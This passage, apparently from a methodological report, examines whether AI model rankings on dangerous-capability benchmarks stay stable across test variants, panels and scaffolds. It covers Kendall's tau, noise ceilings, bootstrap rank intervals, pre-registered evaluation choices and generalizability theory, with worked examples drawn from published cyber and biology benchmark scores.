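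Anyone who has kept each model's answers can make that comparison without running the models again, because the 868 questions are a subset of the original set. It would be better to compare the 868 questions with the 405 that were removed than with the full set, because the full set contains all 868 and the overlap would make the two rankings agree more than they should. If two models swap places, that would suggest that part of one model's lead comes from guessing the answer from the options.

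Smaller format changes can also affect rankings. *RankShift* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing the order of the answer options, or the way the evaluator selects a model's answer, substantially altered language model leaderboards. In *Resurrecting saturated LLM benchmarks with adversarial encoding* (2025), models saw two questions at once and had to pick the right combination of answers, a larger change that sharply lowered their scores.

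Part of such a drop is arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right 81 percent of the time. A model that scores 60 percent on single questions will score 36 percent on pairs. Squaring preserves order, so if nothing else changes, the models should keep the same ranking however far their scores fall. A change in ranking would mean that pairing had affected one model more than another, for instance by causing it to match answers to the wrong questions.

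Translating a test changes the wording of every item but is meant to keep its content. If the models rank in the same order on the translated test, evaluators have some reason to think that a comparison made in English also applies to people who use the models in that language. A change in order can come from the items as well as the models. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Singh and colleagues found that 28 percent of MMLU's questions depended on culturally specific knowledge, and that model rankings on those questions differed from rankings on the whole test. Questions about virology and computer security probably depend less on culture, but a model may refuse a dangerous question in one language and answer it in another, which would change its score without any difference in capability. No one seems to have published a comparison of how the same models rank on a major dangerous-capability test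 and its translation.

### Harder successor tests

Test developers often replace a test with a harder one when the best models approach full marks. This helps in checking how models rank, because two models that both score 98 percent on the old test may score far apart on the new one. The replacement doesn't help if it is too hard. In Paul's example of ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning tests, scores fell from 84.6 percent on the second version to 0.37 percent on the third. When scores are that low, one lucky success can move a model past several others. The successor to the software-engineering benchmark in Paul's data was more useful because scores fell much less and could still separate the models.

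A successor test can show whether the ranking of models holds only if some of the same models are run on both tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added 17 more complex scenarios to PACEbench, a test of autonomous hacking, for a total of 32. They tested 13 newly released models, none of which were among the 21 in the previous year's report. The new scores may describe these models well, but they don't show whether the harder scenarios would have changed the old ranking. Running three or four of the old models on the expanded test would have answered that question.

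### Practical tasks in place of questions

The most important comparison for dangerous capabilities is between tests of knowledge and tests of practical ability. A model that can answer questions about hacking may not be able to break into a computer, so an evaluator who uses questions as a quick first check needs to know whether models rank in the same order on them as on practical tasks.

Two published sets of scores let us calculate this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) gives results for 21 models on several tests of cybersecurity and biology. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight models on practical biology tasks that an AI agent can do with software. For each pair of tests, the table below counts the pairs of models that the two tests rank in the same order and in opposite orders. The remaining pairs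 of models tie on at least one of the two tests, and the tau values are adjusted for ties.

| Tests compared | Models | Same order | Opposite order | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval (cyber questions) and CyBench (hacking challenges) | 21 | 157 pairs | 36 pairs | 0.60 |
| CyBench and PACEbench (attacks on more realistic systems) | 21 | 134 pairs | 11 pairs | 0.71 |
| BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA (both on faults in laboratory protocols) | 21 | 166 pairs | 42 pairs | 0.59 |
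| Fragment Design and Liquid Handling Robot (both from ABC-Bench) | 8 | 9 pairs | 17 pairs | −0.30 |

The cyber questions separate weak models from strong ones fairly well, but they miss some large differences. Qwen-3-32b with step-by-step reasoning turned off scored 73.6 percent on the questions, just above DeepSeek-R1's 73.0. It solved 5 percent of the hacking challenges, while DeepSeek-R1 solved 25 percent.

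The two practical hacking tests agree more closely, but 11 of the 21 models scored zero on PACEbench, so it can't rank those 11 against each other. The tests also used different scaffolds and allowed different numbers of attempts, so some of the disagreement may not come from the tasks.

The biology result is more surprising because both tests are meant to measure the same skill. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find a mistake deliberately introduced into a laboratory protocol, and another model grades its answer. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about what to change when a protocol goes wrong. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on ProtocolQA, 76.9 percent, but scored only 20.9 percent on BioLP-Bench, less than half the 45.1 percent scored by OpenAI's o4-mini. The choice of test also matters for absolute rules. On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini beat the human experts' 38.4 percent, but it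 fell well short of their 79.0 percent on ProtocolQA.

In ABC-Bench, one task is to design pieces of DNA that will join correctly, and another is to program a laboratory robot to do the joining. Models that did well on one often did badly on the other. But with only eight models and ten runs of each task, the negative tau is weak evidence of a real trade-off. Three models also refused at least half of the design samples, and their scores cover only the samples they attempted. Without those three, tau is −0.1. ABC-Bench's developers chose the tasks to cover different skills, so the disagreement is not a fault in the benchmark, but it does mean that an evaluator can't substitute one task for the other.

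Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows a similar pattern. It compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models to argue that releasing Beam adds little risk. How capable Beam looked relative to the other models depended on the test. It came first on a set of questions about human pathogens and tied for third on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. It came eighth on two broader sets of biology questions and eleventh on two practical tasks from ABC-Bench.

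Some of these ranks mean less than they seem to. The top five models on the pathogen questions were within one percentage point on a test of 100 questions. Beam scored only slightly higher than Kimi K3 on virology (52.0 percent to 50.5), while Kimi K3 led Beam by about 11 points on general molecular biology and 18 points on one practical task. When one of the gaps is this small, an evaluator should expect reversals from chance alone before looking for a deeper cause.

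Tests with real people or real laboratories are closer still to the harm in question, but they rarely include enough models to rank. In ABC-Bench, o4-mini guided a laboratory robot through a DNA assembly and succeeded in all three attempts, which is useful evidence of that model's absolute capability. Reflection ran a small trial in which ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to plan how to produce a dangerous virus. The Kimi K3 group had a mean score of 6.6, against 0.4 for the Beam group, but one participant earned about 85 percent of the Kimi K3 group's points, and most people in both groups scored zero. The trial can't establish which model helps novices more, so it can't confirm or overturn a ranking from the question sets.

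### Whether ranking needs only reliability

Paul claims that a test needs only reliability to rank methods, and predicts that variants preserving the test's structure will keep the ranking, while variants that alter it will make scores collapse. Paul's result on paraphrased questions supports the prediction about preserved structure. Lunardi and colleagues generated exactly the same number of paraphrases, 264,761, so Paul's result probably comes from the same data as theirs and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

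The prediction is useful only if evaluators can tell in advance which changes preserve structure. If they decide after seeing whether the models stayed in the same order, no result could show the prediction to be wrong. The two halves of the prediction also differ in that one is about scores and the other is about order, and scores can collapse while the order stays the same.

Whether a reliable ranking is enough depends on what it is for. Reliability is enough if the ranking is only used to predict which model will come first the next time someone runs the same kind of test. But a company deciding whether its new model is more dangerous than a reference model also needs the order on the test to match the order of the models' actual capabilities.

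Salaudeen, Dorner and Hase (2025) state in *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* that comparisons of methods can tolerate distortions that are the same for every model. Suppose a model with true level *t* gets a score *s* = *f*(*t*) + *b*, where *f* is an increasing function and *b* is an error that repeats every time the model takes the test. If *b* is the same for all models, the scores rank them correctly, however inaccurate the scores are, but the ranking may be wrong if *b* varies between models.

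For example, suppose that model X has a true level of 60 and model Y has 64, but some of the answers were in X's training data, which adds eight points to its score. X scores 68 and Y scores 64, so the test ranks them in the wrong order. The ranking is still reliable, because running the test again gives the same order, and so does rewording the questions if X still gives the memorised answers.

Researchers who compare training methods can often keep *b* roughly equal by using the same data for every method, as in the ImageNot experiment. Dangerous-capability evaluators usually compare finished models from different companies. These models have different training data, refuse different requests and work best with different prompts. Paul's distinction is therefore sound for comparing methods, but it doesn't justify ignoring validity when comparing finished models. Reliability is necessary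 in both cases, since a ranking that changes from run to run can't support a decision.

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives a similar example from an older language task, identifying which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. On one dataset, a system called LingMess scored 65.5 and another called LinkAppend scored 64.3. The gap is small, but the two systems ranked in the opposite order on another dataset for the same ability. The reversal is visible only when the two datasets are compared.

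Tied scores can hide a difference between models. Paul found two models that both scored 100 percent on a benchmark, though one was about forty times as sensitive to rewording as the other. An evaluator who treated them as equally capable would be relying on a test with no questions hard enough to separate them.

### Choosing the panel

The panel should resemble the models that the decision is about. A company that wants to know whether its new model is more capable than a strong reference model has to distinguish between two strong models, and it learns little from seeing both beat a much smaller one.

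The Shanghai AI Laboratory's scores show how much the panel can matter. The table gives tau for all 21 models and then for only the leading ones. The leading models can be chosen in two ways because the two tests rank different models at the top.

| Panel | CyBench and PACEbench | BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 models | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Leaders on the first test in the column heading | −0.32 (six models) | 0.00 (five models) |
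| Leaders on the second test in the column heading | 0.48 (six models) | −0.80 (five models) |

The agreement in the full panel comes largely from pairs in which one model is much stronger than the other. The agreement is weaker among the top models in every case, and the five best models on ProtocolQA rank in nearly the reverse order on BioLP-Bench.

These small panels are noisy, and the values depend on where the cut-off falls. The six leaders on CyBench solved between eight and ten of its 40 challenges in a single run, so one or two lucky successes could reorder them. Choosing the leaders by their scores on one test also lowers agreement, because a model that ranked high partly by luck will probably do worse on the other test. The two groups of six in the cyber column differ by only one model, yet replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o moves tau from −0.32 to 0.48.

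Other studies have found the same contrast between wide and narrow panels. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compared ways of measuring how persuasive a model is, using Spearman's rho, another measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1. Rho averaged 0.35 among ten models run locally and 0.00 among five accessed through developers' APIs. Most methods ranked the smallest models near the bottom but ordered the rest differently.

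The top-ranked model can also change even when tau is high. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a large leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Removing one of them left tau at 0.946, but the leading model fell to fourth. Giving the six benchmarks random weights changed the leader in 38 percent of trials. A government that wants to know which model is most capable could therefore get different answers from rankings that agree almost perfectly overall.

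If all the models in a panel are nearly equal, chance will reorder them on any test, even a sound one. The remedy is more items and more runs per item, which is expensive for practical tasks. A few weaker models are therefore worth including as a basic check, since a test that can't rank even those below the leaders has a serious fault. The evaluator should then report agreement among the close models separately, so that agreement on the easy pairs doesn't hide disagreement on the hard ones.

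For a company comparing a new model with a reference, a reasonable panel would include:

- the new model and the reference
- several models of similar ability from other developers, whose training data is likely to differ
- two or three clearly weaker models
- some models that took the previous version of the test

Different settings of one model shouldn't count as separate models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 21 entries include three models that appear twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The two versions of each share most of their training, so they add less evidence than two unrelated models would. Models that refuse many items also need separate treatment, because their scores may reflect willingness to answer more than ability. Where possible, the evaluator should test a version that doesn't refuse.

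### Fixing the choices in advance

With six kinds of variant and several possible panels, an evaluator can usually find some combination in which the order holds. A company that wants to release a model has a reason to look for such a combination, while a critic has a reason to look for one in which the order changes. Either side could make its case from the same published scores in the top-six comparison above. To prevent this, the evaluator should write down the variants and the panel before seeing any results.

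The plan also needs to specify how the test is scored. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compared two benchmarks that ask AI agents to make software run faster. The benchmarks ranked nine of 28 pairs of submissions in opposite orders. When the researchers rescored one benchmark's results with a rule like the other's, the number fell to six, and when they did the reverse, it rose to 11. The agents' work was the same each time, so the scoring rule alone accounted for these changes.

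The number of attempts can matter as much. On the second of the two practical biology tasks, Beam ranked eleventh of 13 by average score and fifth by its best score in three attempts. Both figures are correct. A company worried about an attacker who can try several times and recognise a good answer might prefer the best of three, but it should say so before it knows which figure favours its model.

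Siddiqui and Perera (2026) show in *RehearsalBench* that this kind of planning is practical. They ranked ten models twice, first by how well the models predicted the effects of changes at simulated bank call centres, and then by how well they predicted the results of 33 real changes at organisations. They registered their criteria for agreement before comparing the two rankings, which matched closely. An evaluator could use the same procedure to compare a set of hazardous-knowledge questions with a practical task, although the study's subject is very different from weapons or hacking.

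New models appear so often that a list of names may be out of date before testing begins, so the plan can give a rule for choosing them. For example, it could select the four models from other developers that score highest on a named index on a certain date. That index should be separate from the tests under comparison, so that a lucky score on one of those tests doesn't affect which models are chosen. If the evaluator later adds a model or drops a variant, they should report the result both with and without the change.

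## Measuring how well two orderings agree

An evaluator who has scored the same models on two versions of a test needs to know how closely the two orderings match and how much of any mismatch is due to chance. Evaluators usually summarize the agreement with a single number, Kendall's tau. It is easy to calculate, but when few models are tested, as is common in dangerous-capability work, it may provide little information about the pair of models that a decision depends on.

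### Tau, rho and pairwise agreement

Tau is (*P* − *Q*)/*N*, where *P* is the number of pairs of models in the same order on both versions, *Q* is the number in opposite orders, and *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among *n* models. For the six invented models, where only B and C switch order, tau is (14 − 1)/15, or 0.87.

Spearman's rho is based on *d*, the number of places each model moves: rho = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). B and C each moved one place, so Σ*d*² is 2 and rho is 0.94. Because *d* is squared, one long move lowers rho more than several short moves that add up to the same distance. Rho is usually higher than tau on the same data, so a cut-off for one doesn't suit the other.

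The simplest measure is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, here 14 out of 15, or 93 percent. If there are no ties, this share equals (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means that 95 percent of pairs agree. The percentage is easier to explain to a decision-maker than tau.

All three measures treat a swap at the top of the list much like a swap at the bottom. Other measures, such as AP correlation, give more weight to the top. For each model below first place on one list, AP correlation takes the share of the models above it that also rank above it on the other list. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. For the invented models, it is 0.80. If A and B had swapped instead, it would be 0.60, and if E and F had swapped, it would be 0.92. Tau would be 0.87 in all three cases.

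| Measure | All six models | A, B and C only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 93% | 67% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| AP correlation | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Tied pairs require a different formula, tau-b, which divides *P* − *Q* by √((*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)), where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the numbers of pairs tied on the first and second versions. The choice of formula can change the result a great deal. In the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results for CyBench and PACEbench, 65 of the 210 pairs were tied on at least one of the tests. Tau-b is 0.71, plain tau is 0.59, and leaving out the tied pairs gives 0.85. A report should state which formula it used and how many pairs were tied.

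### How little a short list can prove

Three models can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated tests have a one in six chance of ranking them identically. That chance falls quickly as more models are added.

| Models | Pairs | Chance of perfect agreement between unrelated tests | Tau after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 0.80 |
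| 6 | 15 | 1 in 720 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 21 | 1 in 5,040 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 3.6 million | 0.96 |

Perfect agreement among three models is therefore weak evidence, and even among four it only just passes the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The tau of 0.33 for A, B and C is no evidence of agreement, since unrelated tests would do at least as well half the time. The full panel of six provides much stronger evidence, since unrelated tests would produce at most one flip only once in 120 attempts.

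But "better than chance" is a low standard. It shows only that the two tests have something in common, which few people would have doubted.

### Whether a flip is noise

Suppose B would solve 74 percent of all tasks of a certain kind and C would solve 71 percent. An evaluator draws 200 tasks at random for B and another 200 for C. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 4.5 points, which is larger than the true gap, so C comes out ahead about a quarter of the time. If the evaluator did this twice, the two results would put B and C in opposite orders about 38 percent of the time, even if both tests were sound.

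Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Only the tasks that exactly one model solves affect the difference. If there are 26 such tasks, of which B solves 16 and C solves 10, the standard error falls to about 2.5 points, and the chance of getting the order wrong falls from 25 percent to 12 percent. The benefit depends on the models tending to fail the same tasks, and it disappears if their successes are unrelated.

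McNemar's test is the standard way to check such a result. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 10 if each of the 26 tasks were equally likely to go either way. That probability is about one third, so the result doesn't establish that B is better. CyBench has 40 tasks, but with this degree of overlap, an evaluator would need roughly 1,100 shared tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a three-point gap. Without any overlap, it would take about 3,500.

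Many published rankings don't meet this standard. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied it to a well-known leaderboard of open models and found that 11 of 40 displayed pairs were unresolved. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four of the nine adjacent pairs were unresolved. That number rose to six after correcting for correlated results on questions about the same subject. Hacking tasks that involve the same software or technique probably need a similar correction.

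Running the same tasks many times cannot replace adding more tasks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, gave 20 models about 225 short scenarios, repeating each scenario at least 30 times per model. The models nearly always repeated their answers, so a typical model's thousands of responses contained about as much information as 227 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated runs are more useful for agents, whose results vary more between attempts, but they still don't measure performance on other tasks.

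A flip is well supported only when one model's lead is resolved on the first version and the other's is resolved on the second. B led C by three points on the original version and trailed by two on the rebuilt one. If each version had 200 shared tasks and the overlap described above, neither lead would be resolved, and even the five-point change between versions would be only 1.4 times its standard error. An evaluator who looked for a cause might well find a plausible explanation for a flip that was only chance.

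### The noise ceiling

If chance reorders models with similar scores, even a perfect variant will not reach a tau of 1. The fair comparison is with a noise ceiling, which is the agreement between a test and a resampled copy of itself.

*BenchBrowser* applies this idea by comparing how eight models rank on an established benchmark and on questions retrieved for the same use. To get the ceiling, the researchers repeatedly drew a random subset of the established benchmark, the same size as the retrieved set, and calculated tau between its ranking and the full benchmark's. They then calculated tau between the retrieved set's ranking and those from subsets of the established benchmark. The "rank divergence" is the difference between the two average taus. For some uses, the ranking reversed.

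This ceiling is probably a little too high. It comes from comparing a subset with the full benchmark, which contains the same questions and is less noisy than a small sample. The retrieved set shares no questions with the small, noisy subsets it was compared with, so the results would diverge somewhat even if both sets measured exactly the same thing. Comparing two separate subsets of equal size gives a fairer ceiling, and *BenchBrowser* also reports agreement between equal-sized subsets as a check.

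The mathematics behind this is in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark that ranks 445 ways of making predictions from data tables that contain text. Its items are 108 tables, which the analysis treats as a random sample from a much larger population. If two methods have a true gap of Δ and the difference between their results varies from item to item with standard deviation ν, then a test with *m* items puts them in the right order with probability

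*p* = Φ(Δ√*m*/ν),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x*. The same formula works for B and C. With Δ = 0.03, *m* = 200 and ν = 0.36 for shared tasks, *p* is 0.88.

If a test has probability *p* of putting a pair in the right order, that pair contributes 2*p* − 1 to the test's expected agreement with the true order, and (2*p* − 1)² to its expected agreement with a second, independent test of the same size. The expected tau is the average of these contributions over all pairs. When *p* is 75 percent, a pair contributes 0.5 to the first average but only 0.25 to the second, because the second test can be wrong too. On average, two noisy tests therefore agree less with each other than with the true order.

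*STRABLE* found an expected tau of about 0.86 between two separate sets of 54 tables. Extrapolating from this, it estimated that two sets of 108 tables would agree at about 0.90, and that the ranking on the actual 108 would agree with the true ranking at about 0.93. By the same method, two tests of the six invented models would have an expected tau of 0.94 if the models' original scores were their true levels and each test had 200 independent tasks. One flipped pair gives a tau of 0.87, so the rebuilt version's result is unremarkable.

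The "true ranking" here is only the one that an unlimited supply of similar items would give, and rankings can differ greatly between subsets of those items. *STRABLE* compared the ranking on the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell to the ranking on the third with the most, and tau was only about 0.09. A cyber test that mixes web attacks with reverse engineering could likewise give a very stable overall order that is wrong for one of the two skills.

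### Rank intervals and unresolved pairs

A bootstrap shows how much a ranking depends on the particular tasks in a test. For a test with 200 tasks, the evaluator draws a sample of 200 at random with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate every model's score and rank on that sample, then repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of a model's ranks is its rank interval, and the share of samples in which model B beats model C shows how secure B's lead is. Each sample has to use the same tasks for every model, because otherwise differences in task difficulty add noise to the comparison. If tasks come in related groups, the evaluator should draw whole groups.

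Bootstrap intervals for agreement itself tend to be too low, because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy. One interval in *GYROval* runs from 0.45 to 0.63, although the observed agreement was 0.65. Didenko and colleagues recommend using the lower end as a guide to the worst case and not reading the upper end as a limit.

Another way to get rank intervals is to test each pair of models and count the clear wins and losses, as *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) does. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that clearly beat it, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number it clearly beats. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair resolved if the confidence interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero. It also distinguishes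 intervals for a single model's rank from intervals that hold for all models at once. Intervals for all models must be wider, because testing 15 pairs gives more chances of a false result.

Suppose the six invented models took 200 tasks on each version and their errors were unrelated. At the 5 percent level, without correcting for multiple tests, the two models' scores differ significantly in 13 of the 15 pairs on the original version and in 12 on the rebuilt one.

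| Model | Possible ranks, original version | Possible ranks, rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| C | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| D | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 6 |

All 12 pairs that the rebuilt version resolves are in the same order on the original. Both versions rank D, E and F, in that order, below the other three, and the rebuilt version can't separate A, B and C. Reporting these results is more useful than reporting a tau of 0.87.

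Treating the unresolved pairs as ties and calculating tau-b can cause a problem that *Evaluating D-MERIT of Partial-annotation on Information Retrieval* (2024) describes. Tau-b assumes that if one model ties with a second and the second ties with a third, the first also ties with the third. This can be false when a test can only resolve gaps above a certain size. If three models score 74, 70 and 66 on a test that can only resolve gaps of five points or more, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first beats the third.

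The evaluator can avoid this difficulty by reporting how many pairs both versions resolve in the same order, how many they resolve in opposite orders, and how many at least one version leaves unresolved. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023), a study of cheaper ways to judge search results, uses two related measures. Precision is the share of pairs resolved by the cheaper method that the full method also resolves, and recall is the share of pairs resolved by the full method that the cheaper method also resolves. With the original version of the invented test as the full method, precision is 12 out of 12 and recall is 12 out of 13.

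Two models in an unresolved pair may still differ in capability. A test with very few tasks leaves almost every pair unresolved, so it would almost never contradict another test. A company could therefore pass a check for flips by running a smaller version of the test, so the report should include the number of unresolved pairs.

### The 0.9 cut-off

Many studies treat a tau of 0.9 or more as proof that two rankings are equivalent, a cut-off that comes from Voorhees's experiments with search engines. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) reports that her correlations ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 when she changed the relevance judgments, and that she concluded values above 0.9 could be considered reliable. She argued that if changing the human assessor alters the order this much, no comparison can be more precise, so the cut-off was a noise ceiling for one kind of test.

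Researchers still apply tau to quite different data. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) compared rankings based on automated relevance judgments with rankings based on reference judgments, found tau values from 0.90 to 0.93, and concluded that the rankings were equivalent.

The right ceiling can depend on how systems are scored, even within one dataset. *Overview of EIREX 2010* compared 5,000 random pairs of judgment sets for search systems and found an average tau of 0.93 for two measures that consider the first 100 results, 0.87 for the share of relevant documents among the first ten, and 0.74 for a measure that depends only on where the first relevant document appears. With the last measure, a variant that reached 0.8 would fail the 0.9 rule even though it agreed better than equally valid judgment sets do on average.

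The number of flips allowed by the 0.9 threshold also depends on panel size. With six models or fewer, a single flip puts tau below 0.9, so only perfect agreement passes. The threshold allows nine flips with 20 models, and 26 with the 33 systems in Voorhees's first study. One of the allowed flips could be between the two models a company needs to compare.

Weak entries can also raise tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) re-examined a comparison in which rankings of 75 search systems based on human and machine judgments had a tau of 0.89. Without the 15 weakest systems, tau fell to 0.84, so about 8 percent of the remaining pairs were in opposite orders. One system scored 0.81 with machine judgments and 0.63 with human ones.

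*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower standard, calling an average tau above 0.7 between benchmarks "high". The researchers also built shortened benchmarks with about 35 percent of the original questions, which ranked models much as the full ones did, with an average tau of 0.93. But when they repeatedly resampled the questions, the average agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.69. The 0.93 would pass the 0.9 rule, but the overlap between the short and full versions raises it. The 0.69 is a better guide to how well rankings would agree on new questions.

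One advantage of a fixed cut-off is that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. An evaluator can keep this advantage by writing down in advance how they will calculate the noise ceiling and how far below it the agreement may fall.

### When good agreement hides large moves

*GYROval* shows how much models' ranks can move even when agreement between orderings clearly beats chance. Each scenario offers two defensible choices, and a model's score for a value is how often it picks the choice associated with that value. Didenko and colleagues compared the ranks when the models acted as an adviser, acted as an agent, chose on someone's behalf or judged another person's behaviour. They also varied the topic, the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

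The study used Kendall's W, which measures agreement among two or more rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. The value expected by chance is one divided by the number of rankings, so a W of 0.51 is about twice the chance level for four rankings (0.25) but almost exactly the chance level for two (0.5). Agreement was above chance in every comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in all four roles on both value scales, but some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places out of 20. One of these, gpt-oss-120b, ranked 4th in one role and 18th in another.

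Whether such movement is surprising depends on the noise ceiling. The table gives the average rho between rankings on the sacred-to-secular values scale, one of the two scales.

| What changed | Average rho | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Role | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Language | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The topics have a low rho, but it is close to the highest that 16 scenarios per topic could produce, so the result is consistent with a perfectly stable order. The languages have a much higher rho but still show a real change in order, because the models answered translations of the same scenarios and repeated their answers almost exactly. Judging by the middle column alone, a reader would wrongly conclude that the order is more stable across languages than across topics.

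Siddiqui and Perera found a close match between forecasts for simulated and real changes, with a rho of 0.92 across 12 models. The match depended heavily on two of the 33 real changes, both from a US bank. Without them, rho fell to 0.73. The 95 percent bootstrap interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92, which is too narrow because it treats the simulated ranking as exact.

The same five models led both rankings and the same three came last. The models in fourth to eighth place on the real changes had nearly equal scores, so small differences could reorder them. A test of whether the 12 models' real-world scores differed gave a p-value of 0.07, which is weak evidence that they did. The simulated ranking put 89 percent of pairs of models in the same order as the real one, equivalent to a tau of about 0.79. The result would pass a 0.9 cut-off for rho but fail the same cut-off for tau.

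These results are consistent with the finding that the rankings agree, since rho stayed above the study's preset minimum of 0.4 for this check. But they also show why an evaluator should leave out each source of tasks in turn. If two hacking challenges out of 33 account for much of the agreement, a decision-maker should know that before relying on it.

### Reporting the pairs that matter

A company that wants to skip further testing for models no more capable than C needs to know how each new model compares with C. The order of E and F is irrelevant, although it counts as much towards tau as the order of B and C. The most useful result is therefore the probability that each relevant pair is in the right order.

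The *STRABLE* formula gives an approximate answer if the evaluator uses the observed gap in place of the true one and has no prior reason to favour either model. The table shows the results for the invented models, assuming 200 tasks per version and unrelated errors. The last column averages the two gaps, which makes sense only if both versions measure the same capability.

| Claim | Probability, original version | Probability, rebuilt version | Probability, both versions |
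|---|---|---|---|
| A is more capable than C | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| B is more capable than C | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| D is less capable than C | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

The company can skip further tests of D but should not skip them for A. B is slightly more likely than not to be the more capable model, but a rule based only on the order on the rebuilt version would exempt it from further testing.

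For each pair that affects the decision, an evaluator should report:

- the gap on each version, with its uncertainty
- the number of tasks, and how many of them only one of the two models solved
- the probability that the pair is in the right order
- whether the order changes when any one group of tasks is left out, or under other reasonable ways of running the test

Tau for the whole panel and its noise ceiling can accompany these figures. The company also has to choose how much risk of a wrong order it will accept, and it should do so before testing. If it exempts a model only when there is at most a 5 percent chance that the model is more capable than the reference, D qualifies but B does not. To exempt B, the company would need to run more tasks and get a result that clearly put B below C.

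## Separating models from the tasks and scaffolds used to test them

A noise ceiling shows how much a ranking would change with new tasks of the same kind. But a different scaffold can also change the ranking, and running more tasks on the same scaffold won't reveal this. Evaluators need a way to measure how much the model, tasks and scaffold each contribute to the scores.

Generalizability theory was designed for this problem. Lee Cronbach, Goldine Gleser and two colleagues set it out in their 1972 book *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and many researchers now follow Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook *Generalizability Theory*. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that classical test theory treats measurement error as a single quantity, whereas generalizability theory divides it among sources such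 as markers, questions and occasions. A typical use is an essay exam, where a student's mark depends partly on the question and partly on the marker. In a test of AI agents, scaffolds correspond to the markers.

### Dividing up the variation

Suppose an evaluator runs several models on the same tasks with each of several scaffolds, and the average score is 50 percent. Model X averages 60 percent across the scaffolds, ten points above the overall average. Scaffold 1 averages 55 percent across the models, five points above it. If these two effects added up, X would score 65 percent with scaffold 1. If X actually scores 72, the other seven points come from the combination, because scaffold 1 suits X better than it suits the other models.

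The ten points and the five points are main effects, and the seven points are an interaction. Tasks also have main effects, since some are harder than others for every model, and they can interact with both models and scaffolds. Variance measures the size of each source of variation as the average of its squared effects.

The residual is whatever is left over, including luck and cases where a model does unusually well on one task with one scaffold. An evaluator who runs each combination of model, task and scaffold only once can't tell these apart. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analyzed 14,400 automated essay scores but had only one score for each combination of student, task and two components of the scoring software, so it treated the whole residual as error.

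Repeated runs on the same items show how much scores vary by chance. In an example from NIST's *New Report*, a group of models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on questions about whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table problem, but their scores varied more between table problems than between validity questions. Extra runs would therefore help more with the validity questions, and extra items would help more with the table problems.

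The evaluator also has to decide which sources of variation count as error. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all questions of that kind, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Similarly, differences between scaffolds count as error if the conclusion is meant to cover untested scaffolds, but not if it concerns only the scaffold used in the test.

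### Which differences change the order

A task or scaffold that is equally hard for every model has a main effect, which lowers all the scores without changing their order. A scaffold that suits one model better than another creates an interaction, which changes the gap between their scores and can reverse their order if the gap is small. Interactions and luck can cause errors in both the ranking and the level of the scores, while main effects cause errors only in the level.

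*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models using four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks and found both kinds of effect. All three models scored worst with the ReAct scaffold, which is a main effect. Another scaffold, which provides worked examples to the model, tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which is an interaction. However, with so few tasks, this meant the gap grew only from one task to three.

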